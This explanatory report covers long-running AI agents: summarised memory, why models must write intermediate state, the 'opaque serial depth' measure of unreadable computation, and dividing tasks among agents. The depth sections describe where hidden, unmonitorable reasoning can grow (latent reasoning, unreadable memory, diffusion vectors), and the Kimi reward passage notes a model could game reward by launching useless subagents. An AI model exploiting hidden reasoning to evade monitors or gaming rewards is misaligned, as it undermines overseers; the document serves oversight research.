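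Summarizing the older turns should barely affect the running total, because the latest total is in the recent turns. A summary may even help by removing old mistakes from view. The main danger is a miscopied total.

In the setting task, the model might be correcting spelling at step 40 when it has to judge that a port number is worth keeping, and every later summary has to keep it too. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the number, it remains after five summaries in about 59% of runs. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that the agent cannot tell from a summary alone what was left out.

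In the redesign, the program's files record most of the decisions, so a summary can leave those out. The files may not record why the agent rejected an alternative, or that a choice was provisional.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well an agent could finish a task from a summary of its history, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models reduce the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the successful run had left. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

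The effect depended on where the task kept its state:

| Point at which the summary replaced the history | Search tasks solved | Coding tasks solved | Coding tasks solved from the files alone, without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In search, almost everything the agent has learned is in the conversation, so a later summary can lose more information. In coding, much of the progress is already in the files, and this externalised state survives any summary. The summaries still added about 14 percentage points at the later two stages, probably because they recorded decisions and next steps that the files did not show.

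The mistakes in the summaries resemble the failures of the setting task and the redesign. Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as a settled fact were more common in runs that stopped too early (57%) than in runs that used up their actions (46%).

The average loss of 43% probably overstates what happens in practice. The coding histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which any current model could have kept in full, and the limit on actions left no room to look things up again. Some failures would also have happened anyway. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time passes all three screening runs 73% of the time, so the selected tasks must include some that it does not always solve.

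Carried state may also matter less in ordinary coding than in these tests. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated how much information the coding agent OpenHands needed at once in each of 3,592 runs. Runs that needed more were not significantly more likely to fail, once the researchers controlled for run length and task difficulty.

### Do larger context windows remove the problem?

With a context window of a million tokens, an agent doing the setting task may almost never need to forget anything, at least within one session. All 16 rules in Mohammadi and colleagues' study stayed in the context throughout.

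A larger context window does not correct a wrong total or reconcile conflicting decisions. Agents with the whole history in view still did badly on *MemoryArena*, whose tasks mostly fit within current windows. In Chen and Paracha's tests, GPT-5-mini had an average success rate of 14.8% with the full history, above the 10.6% without memory but below Leto's 18.3%. In the web applications that Kim and colleagues took apart, scores also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length.

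An agent can fail to use even a single fact that is still in view, because it has to recognize that the fact matters. Chen and Paracha distinguish the "memorization gap" (the system no longer holds a fact) from the "serving gap" (the system holds the fact but does not supply it when the agent needs it). In their example, a user asks for a hotel without repeating that she uses a wheelchair. A search for memories that resemble the request finds her other hotel preferences but not the wheelchair, and the agent books a room she cannot use.

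A larger window closes the memorization gap, but the agent still has to pick out the relevant fact. Chen and Paracha tested this with conversations in which a user states a preference, talks about other things for ten turns and then makes a request the preference applies to. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-4o-mini followed the preference in 3.3% of cases. With Leto, which puts a short profile of the user in front of every request, it did so in 60.5%. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and newer models would presumably do better.

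Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar problem when agents had enough storage but a poor rule for what to keep. In their version with 16 results, the agent had room for all of them, but discarding the least recently used result gave 41% accuracy. Keeping exactly the last 16 gave 93%, as did restoring the discarded results. Keeping the last 16 works because the task never needs anything older. In the setting task, the agent should keep the port number and forget the spelling corrections, but at step 3 nothing indicates that it will need the port.

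## Why a language model must write down its intermediate state

A language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step calculation between one token and the next, so it has to write down intermediate results to work through a long chain of dependent steps. Notes and files therefore help an agent calculate as well as preserve facts.

A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run of its network from input to output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers (26 in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model). All the tokens go through the stack at the same time. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and the next layer works on the results. A longer text therefore adds work to the pass but hardly any span, because the number of layers is the same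 for ten tokens as for a hundred thousand.

A transformer's internal results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A pass can use what the network computed for earlier tokens, but its tenth layer has access only to the ninth layer's output for those tokens, so using earlier results never makes a chain of computation longer than the stack of layers. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through the token the model emits, which enters the next pass at the bottom layer.

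### Five balls in five boxes

Suppose that balls A, B, C, D and E lie in boxes 1 to 5, and a text lists n swaps. Swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping boxes 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives E B A D C, so the order matters. Each step is trivial, and someone following the list only has to remember the current arrangement, which takes less than seven bits because there are 120 possible arrangements.

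A solver can combine the swaps in pairs instead of applying them one at a time, because any series of swaps amounts to one rearrangement of the boxes. As with the 1,024 numbers, combining 1,024 swaps this way takes ten rounds. If each layer of a transformer carried out one round, ten layers would be enough, but a list twice as long would need eleven.

Computer scientists describe such limits by the circuits (networks of simple gates) that could solve a problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Its gates can take any number of inputs and count them. NC¹ allows only two inputs per gate, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of pairing rounds does. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most specialists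 believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰. Such transformers can still track some kinds of state exactly. For example, if a text describes a light switch being flipped many times, whether it ends up where it started depends only on whether the number of flips is even or odd, and attention can count all the flips at once. More elaborate counting is enough to track the positions of three or four balls as they are swapped.

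Five balls are different because any problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of rearrangements of five objects whose final arrangement gives the answer, as David Barrington proved in 1989. To check whether X and Y are both true, for example, one applies a rearrangement P if X is true and Q if Y is true, then undoes P if X is true and undoes Q if Y is true. If either is false, the balls return to where they started. If both are true, undoing P before Q leaves some balls in different places, provided that P and Q are well chosen. With five balls, the resulting rearrangement can serve as the P or Q of a larger formula, to any level of nesting. With four, a third level of nesting always puts every ball back, whether the formula is true or false.

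A fixed-depth transformer that could follow five balls through lists of every length could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, which would contradict the conjecture. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following a chess game contains the same problem, if each move gives only its starting and target squares. They also prove that two newer designs, S4 and Mamba, have the same limit. In their experiments, neither transformers nor these newer designs learned to combine rearrangements with a fixed number of layers. A simple recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, learned to do so with one layer.

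The ball problem is highly parallel in the ordinary sense, as the ten rounds show, although researchers in this field often call it inherently sequential. The theory implies only that each fixed transformer must fail on some lists beyond some unspecified length. With one round per layer, 26 layers would be enough for 67 million swaps, far more than any current context window can hold. If a real model fails on a short list, the cause is probably something other than depth.

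### What each written token adds

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that the same conjecture implies that no transformer of fixed depth can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Writing down intermediate results removes this obstacle. If a model writes the new arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to combine one arrangement with one swap, so a longer list of swaps needs more text instead of more layers.

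*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that a transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input, provided the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. The ball problem is one of these, with 120 states. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the transformer gains little. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth compute anything that a circuit of about T gates can.

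They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder required very few layers. The other three tasks were combining rearrangements, repeated squaring (the calculation behind time-lock puzzles) and finding the output of a circuit. A few layers were enough for these three when the transformers wrote out their steps. Otherwise, they needed many layers or could not learn the tasks. In theory, a transformer that can write unlimited text can imitate any computer program, because the text can hold the contents of the computer's memory.

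These proofs show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training finds them.

### What trained models do with a list of swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the activations of small models that had learned the task. They trained models such as Pythia-160M on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, requiring the models to give the arrangement after each one without writing out any reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to read the current arrangement from the activations at each layer. They also ran the models on an altered list, replaced some of the activations with those from the original list, and checked whether the models gave the original answer again.

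The number of settled positions grew roughly exponentially with depth, as it would if the models combined neighbouring stretches of the list in pairs. Some models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and then found the rest by pairing. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, in which each further layer would settle one more position. The models were perfect on lists up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones.

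Large models not trained on this task can do much worse. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), a preprint from the company Attractor Dynamics, reports a test in which Qwen3.8-27B had to combine two rearrangements of five items. The model was right in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. Without visible reasoning, it usually repeated the second rearrangement. A lack of depth can't explain the failures, because combining two rearrangements takes only one lookup in a 120 × 120 table. The model apparently had not learned that table or did not use it.

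Writing down its intermediate state helped Qwen, but the model still made mistakes on long lists. Its final answer was right in every test at 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, and it wrote about 240 tokens per rearrangement in those tests. At 256 rearrangements, it got the full sequence right in only one of four tests.

Lee also gave ten stronger models documents in which five people swap rooms. On the longest documents, with 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning alone. Five of the other models solved at most one. Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at each length. This fits the theoretical result that the text must grow in proportion to the length of the list. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 24 tokens per swap for the shortest documents and 16 for the longest, so it may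 have combined several swaps at a time. Five documents per length is a small sample, and in one of the longest everybody ended up in their original room, so a model could get it right by ignoring the swaps.

### Notes, files, code and tests

An agent can also record its intermediate state in notes or files. A token makes a result from the end of one forward pass available at the start of the next, and a note or file does the same between sessions. An agent halfway through a million swaps could hand over to another by writing down the current order of the five letters and the number of the line it had reached. Reasoning text preserves this state only until the harness removes it from the context.

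Code can also do the serial work instead of the model. A ten-line program carries out a million swaps in one turn, so the interaction depth is 1 even though the chain of swaps is long. Lee tested a version of this in which a model read the room documents in blocks of 50 lines and listed who had swapped, and an ordinary program applied the swaps in order. All seven models that did the task this way at every length solved every document, including four that had solved none of the longest by reasoning alone. The model can read the blocks in parallel, because reading one swap doesn't depend on reading any other. Sonnet's median time on the longest documents fell from 136 seconds to 10, and its cost fell by 55%.

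The documents were an easy case, since a simple text-matching pattern and a short program also solved all of them without a language model. Free-form writing is harder to read. On 500 comments from software issue trackers, a small model that Lee had adapted for the task identified the recorded change in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that guessed from frequencies. An agent can leave the calculation to code, but it still has to turn a messy report into input the code can use.

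Tests let an agent on a later pass check the state saved in the files without knowing how it got there, as they did for the agents rebuilding programs in MirrorCode.

External state can preserve an error as reliably as a fact. In another experiment, Lee had a model with only 0.8 billion parameters read 43,687 rearrangements per text. A small added component identified each rearrangement, and an external table combined them. The system made no mistakes on the first 299 texts. It made one mistake on another 299, at the 278th item of one text, and every state from that item on was wrong, 43,410 in all.

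An error in some kinds of state, such as a running total, lasts unless another mistake happens to cancel it. In other kinds, an error lasts only until a new value replaces the old one. If an agent misreads a product's price as $30, the mistake lasts until someone sets a new price. An agent's notes contain both kinds of state. The agent replaces a wrong list of failing tests the next time it runs them. But a wrong note about which currency the customer wants affects everything the agent then builds, and new code that agrees with the note makes it look correct.

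Recording doubt limits the damage from misreadings. Lee replayed 24 of the models' misreadings through a system that kept several possible states whenever a reading was uncertain. It never labelled a wrong state as exact, whereas a system that always accepted the likeliest reading was wrong at 89,964 positions. But without a later observation to rule out the alternatives, between 74% and 99.7% of positions in the long texts had no exact answer. An agent can get such an observation by running a test or rereading the original file. In an early trial, leaving out doubtful items cut the share of correct final states from 80.2% to at most 1.5%.

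The system doesn't doubt every misreading, though. It accepted a 25th because the reading looked certain, and the error did no harm only because earlier doubts had already stopped the system from labeling its state exact.

### Measuring the longest unreadable chain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the argument about layers into a measure called opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. Counting layers is simpler but less precise, because designers disagree on what a layer is and one layer can do much more than another.

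They define depth through circuits with two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (the length of the longest path through C)

where the number of gates in C must be at most a fixed power of the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace almost any computation. The researchers then mark the readable points in the computation, such as the input and every token the model writes. If fᵤ is the function that produces readable point u from the readable points before it, then

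opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(fᵤ)

In a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first hidden layer has a depth of 2, one step for a multiplication and one for a simple function. The second has a depth of 4 because it also adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output layer has a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

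Nobody can search all the circuits that compute a function, so the researchers calculate the depth of one valid circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For the Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model. The bound for the 27B model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. Going from one token to 131,072 adds only 340, because attention sums the information from all positions in pairs, then sums those results in pairs, and so on.

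A depth of 11,662 counts single additions and multiplications, not steps of reasoning. Most of these operations are inside long sums, and training may never have taught the model to use them as a chain. With its reasoning off, GPT-5.4 could trace a branch for at most seven steps, although its depth is probably in the thousands too.

The bounds also depend on how carefully someone looks for a shallow circuit. The researchers' automatic calculator gives 14,856 for the 27B model, 27% more than the hand calculation. It gives 4,096 for a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, so the researchers conclude that this design probably lowers depth. But a later calculation with the same tool gives a higher bound for Google's mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235) than for the conventional Gemma 4 31B (13,750).

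### How the hidden chain grows

Some designs let an unreadable chain continue past the end of a forward pass. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in the activations at each position, and K the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing text.

| Design | Route of the longest unreadable chain | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | Up through the layers once | L(log T + log D) |
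| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text, token by token | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | Up through all the layers again at every reasoning step | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory | Through every earlier session that added to the memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the serial depth by about a thousand. A model with unreadable memory loads stored activations, continues the calculation and stores the result, so the chain can grow for as long as the system runs. Readable notes don't lengthen the chain, because the depth count restarts at each note.

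Some designs that pass a hidden state along the text do not belong in the second row. Mamba usually runs that way, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a mathematically equivalent parallel calculation adds only a little depth. Since the measure uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

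### DiffusionGemma

Text diffusion models can carry intermediate state in a form that people can't read. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes. Each pass gives the next a readable draft of the text and, for every position, an unreadable vector (a list of numbers) that blends the tokens the model predicts are likely.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth under both assumptions. If the vectors are unreadable, the chain runs through all 48 passes and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma came from. If the vectors are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, so the higher bound would typically be about a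 third as large.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors carry anything that people could not read. They limited each vector to the eight most likely tokens at its position, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. With the 3% threshold, most of the remaining tokens matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were similar in meaning. With the top eight, many could not be interpreted, perhaps because the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary. The evidence for the lower figure is fairly good, but it applies to one model. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs or more reinforcement learning could make the vectors much harder to read.

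### The redefinition of November 2026

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left the choice of readable points to the user. They suggested either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or asking what training optimised that point to do. The first method works only on a finished model, and the second requires weighing different training influences against each other. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, wanted a number that a company could determine before training, from the model's design and training plan. They call their version NLS depth, short for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth.

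They count text as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must first have been trained to imitate material that people understand, such as prose, code or images. It must write only in tokens that got their meaning from that training. And nobody may have altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations. The text still counts as readable after ordinary later training, even if that training makes the reasoning illegible. The researchers accept this drawback in exchange for a measure that requires less judgement.

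They also changed the gates. A gate can now compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. The earlier limit was a fixed power of the number of parameters, which means little for a single network. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and applying a simple function takes three levels of gates in the first version and one in the second. The changes lower the bound for the same model, Gemma 3 1B, from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. The researchers advise companies with secret designs to report their depth as a multiple of a public model's.

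For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂D + log₂T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 values per position and a context of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result. Long agent runs add nothing to this. If an agent works for days, summarises its history in text, keeps text notes and exchanges messages with other agents, the NLS depth of the whole run is still that of one forward pass.

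Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that NLS depth would double every three to four years if current trends continue. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

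The new definition has an acknowledged flaw. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high NLS depth because each of the model's 61 layers repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 to the total. This rescaling uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any hidden reasoning.

The definition does not settle the disagreement about DiffusionGemma either. Sheffield and colleagues class it as a high-depth model because its vectors are not text and had no clear human meaning when training began. They doubt that researchers will be able to interpret such vectors as reliably in larger models. Engels and colleagues' measurements show that the model's depth differs by a factor of 26 depending on whether the vectors count as readable.

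## Dividing a long task among several agents

Extra agents can speed up separate pieces of work but not steps that must be done in order, so comparing one agent with a team could test how far a task divides. A clear speed-up is informative because the task's span, the time needed for its longest chain of dependent steps, cannot be longer than the time the team took. A lack of speed-up is harder to interpret, because the steps may have to be done in order, or the agents may have divided the task badly or got in each other's way.

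### One agent or a team on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and gave every arrangement the same instructions, tools and total budget.

The study tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicate, and the system just joins their outputs. Centralized teams have an orchestrator, which also checks the results. Decentralized teams discuss their work in rounds, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some discussion among the agents. The table gives the success rate of single agents and the range of relative changes reported for the teams.

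| Benchmark | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

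On financial analysis, centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent read the sources one at a time and covered fewer of them.

In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third craft the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages.

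This contrast fits the idea that teams help when a task splits into separate pieces but not when its steps form a chain, but the study did not measure span. Its closest measure, a score for how sequential and difficult each benchmark is, is almost the same for financial analysis (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42). Kim and colleagues attribute the opposite results on these benchmarks to decomposability, which they judged from transcripts after seeing the results.

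They also found that teams rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule held for 94% of model-benchmark pairs on the two software benchmarks. It can't fully explain the PlanCraft results, because using a team hurt performance far more there than on SWE-bench Verified, even though single agents succeeded about as often on both. The order of the steps is a plausible reason.

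Some of the loss on PlanCraft may come from the limited token budget. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns and hybrid teams took 44.3, so a team with the same number of tokens has far fewer for each turn. A team with more tokens might do better, though not faster. The budgets may not have been equal in practice, however. Hybrid teams had one fifth as many successes per token as single agents at nearly the same success rate (45.2% against 46.6%), which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. The single agents' average of seven turns is also short, so these results are weak evidence about projects that take days.

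### Rediscovered context and clashing assumptions

Brent's limits and Amdahl's law assume that handing off work adds no overhead. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of it when work is handed to an agent. The first is re-exploration, in which each new worker must rediscover what the orchestrator already knows, such as how the project is organised and which decisions are final. The second is alignment, the effort of reconciling outputs based on different assumptions. For example, one agent may store dates as text while another expects numbers, whereas a single agent would have made that choice once and remembered it.

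SquidAgent divides a job into layers of subtasks that do not depend on each other. It runs a layer in parallel only if

sum of τᵢ > max of τᵢ + C(re-exploration) + C(alignment)

where τᵢ is the cost of subtask i. The left side is the cost for one agent. The right side is the cost of the slowest worker plus the two overheads.

Lin and colleagues measure these costs in output tokens because models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Across 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual time was only 0.16, compared with 0.77 for tokens. However, token counts don't include time spent waiting for tools.

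The system also tries to reduce the overheads. Each worker starts from a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it has little to rediscover, and the orchestrator writes down shared conventions before the workers start. Suppose a textbook has six chapters of 4,000 tokens each and the conventions take 2,000. One agent must write 24,000 tokens in sequence, while parallel workers reduce the sequence to 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000, so the ratio is 4. Four appendices of 2,000 tokens each that refer to each other might need 2,400 tokens of conventions, which gives a ratio of 8,000/4,400, or about 1.8. SquidAgent requires a ratio above 1.9, to allow for bad estimates, so a single agent would write the appendices.

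On nine writing and programming tasks, SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Quality was about the same (98.2% against 97.1% on a checklist graded by another Claude model). Only one of the six other orchestration systems produced words faster than plain Claude Code, so overhead can easily cancel the gain from dividing the work. In a separate test on four tasks, running every eligible layer in parallel cut SquidAgent's output per second by 32%.

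Lin and colleagues designed the nine tasks themselves, and one of them shows how rough the estimates can be. The task was to write a mathematics reference with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. SquidAgent estimated a ratio between 1.8 and 2.0 for the appendices, so parallel workers should have needed about half the time. But the whole task went faster when one agent wrote the appendices in sequence, at 45 to 51 words per second instead of 34 to 41, because the estimate did not include much of the time alignment takes. The threshold of 1.9 prevents this mistake, but the researchers chose it using this task.

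Overheads also grow with the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent in web development were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent added more tokens to the total than the average agent was already using, whereas tokens per agent would have kept falling if the agents were only sharing a fixed amount of work.

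### Which files to give to which agent

An orchestrator can also limit the overhead by choosing carefully where to divide the task. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, present Co-Coder, which decides how to assign the files of a software project to agents. A language model first plans the project, listing what each file will define and which other files it will use. Co-Coder turns the plan into a graph and looks for the division P that minimises

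T(P) = W(P) + α · C(P)

W(P) is the length of the critical path when each agent writes one file at a time. C(P), the communication term, is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α is its weight.

Suppose file A takes two minutes to write, and files B and C, which both use A, take five minutes each. One agent needs 12 minutes. If a second agent writes C, the critical path is seven minutes, so dividing the work saves time if telling the second agent about A takes less than five minutes. But if C also uses B, the critical path is 12 minutes even with two agents, and communication only adds time.

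Co-Coder cannot try every way of dividing the files, so it uses heuristics. It gives files that many others depend on to separate agents, and puts files that depend on many others in one group, to be done last. It divides the rest into groups of closely linked files. An agent can start on a file as soon as its dependencies are ready.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 28 Python projects from two benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini for every method. The table shows the averages.

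| Method | Tests passed, 10 small projects | Time | Cost | Tests passed, 18 larger projects | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

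On the small projects, using one agent per file cost 44% more than using one agent and saved no time. The agents wrote files that did not fit together and then had to redo them.

Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent in tests passed was larger on projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). This is surprising because dense dependencies leave less room for parallel work. Yang and colleagues explain that uncoordinated agents produce more conflicts on such projects, but this doesn't explain an advantage over a single agent, which has no other agents to conflict with. A more likely reason is that each Co-Coder agent sees only a small group of related files, both when writing them and when repairing failed tests. If so, part of the improvement would come from shorter contexts and would remain even if the agents worked one after another.

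A project is best left undivided when nearly every file depends on nearly every other. Co-Coder puts all the files of such a project in one group, and a single agent does the work in sequence.

### Critical steps and training for parallel work

The span of a finished run can be a training target as well as a measurement. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a measure called critical steps, whose underlying idea they credit to the developers of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A main agent repeatedly sends out a group of subagents, waits for all of them to report and then continues. The run's critical steps are

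C(crit) = N(main) + the sum, over all groups, of the steps of the slowest subagent in the group

where N(main) is the number of steps the main agent takes itself. Dividing the total steps of all the agents by the critical steps gives the run's speed-up.

If the main agent takes 6 steps and four parallel subagents take 8, 10, 12 and 30, the total is 66 steps, of which 36 (6 + 30) are critical, so the speed-up is 66/36, or 1.8. Dividing the same 60 subagent steps equally would reduce the critical steps to 21 and raise the speed-up to 3.1. Adding a fifth subagent that takes 30 steps and contributes nothing would also raise the original speed-up, to 2.7 (96/36), but the task would finish no sooner. Wu and colleagues therefore report the speed-up alongside critical steps, accuracy and tokens.

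The same problem affects training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward that Moonshot used for Kimi's main agent:

r = r(task) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish)

The first term rewards a good result. The second rewards a real speed-up over working in sequence, which encourages the model to try delegating when it might otherwise rarely do so. The third rewards getting every subagent to finish, which discourages the model from launching subagents that serve no purpose. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the result counted and the model could not gain reward by launching needless subagents. The company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce this.

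A model may also learn to shorten its critical path without any reward for speed. Wu and colleagues trained main agents and subagents together and rewarded only correct answers, but did not credit a subagent for a misleading report or blame it for a useful one. Compared with giving every agent the same credit, this improved accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, by 2.5 percentage points and cut critical steps by 24.5%. The steps probably fell because better reports reduce repeated searching.

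Running more agents at once does not necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a February 2026 Anthropic post by Nicholas Carlini, describes a project that was easy to divide at first, then impossible, then easy again. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The aim was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

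The agents had no orchestrator. Each worked in its own container (an isolated software environment) on its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by writing a file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted only one file, and the other agent had to choose a different task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, removed its claim and ended its session. The harness then started a new session with an empty context.

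The agents therefore worked in succession as well as in parallel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. Every new session had to re-explore the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on its state. The agents also often duplicated code already in the project, and Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones until he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

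At first, the work was easy to share, because the compiler was failing hundreds of independent tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

Parallel work stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one very large program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. This resembles METR's debugging example.

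Carlini restored the parallelism with GCC, an established C compiler that already compiles the kernel correctly. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files from Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the fault.

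Suppose Claude's compiler gets 10 of 1,000 files wrong. A kernel built entirely with it always fails, and the failure doesn't show which files are wrong. If an agent instead uses Claude's compiler for 100 random files and a working compiler for the rest, there is about a 39% chance that exactly one of the 100 is bad, and repeatedly halving the set finds it in about seven builds. Another agent with a different random set will usually find a different fault. This method misses faults that appear only when Claude's compiler builds two particular files together, and the agents later had to search for such pairs separately.

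The kernel bug repairs hardly depended on each other, but the agents could observe only one bug at a time. Comparing one agent with 16 would have wrongly suggested that the work was inherently serial, because a better way of observing the bugs was available. That method required a finished compiler to compare with, which a project building something new usually lacks.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed it and said it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted in Willison, *The Claude C Compiler*). The code it generates runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations switched off.

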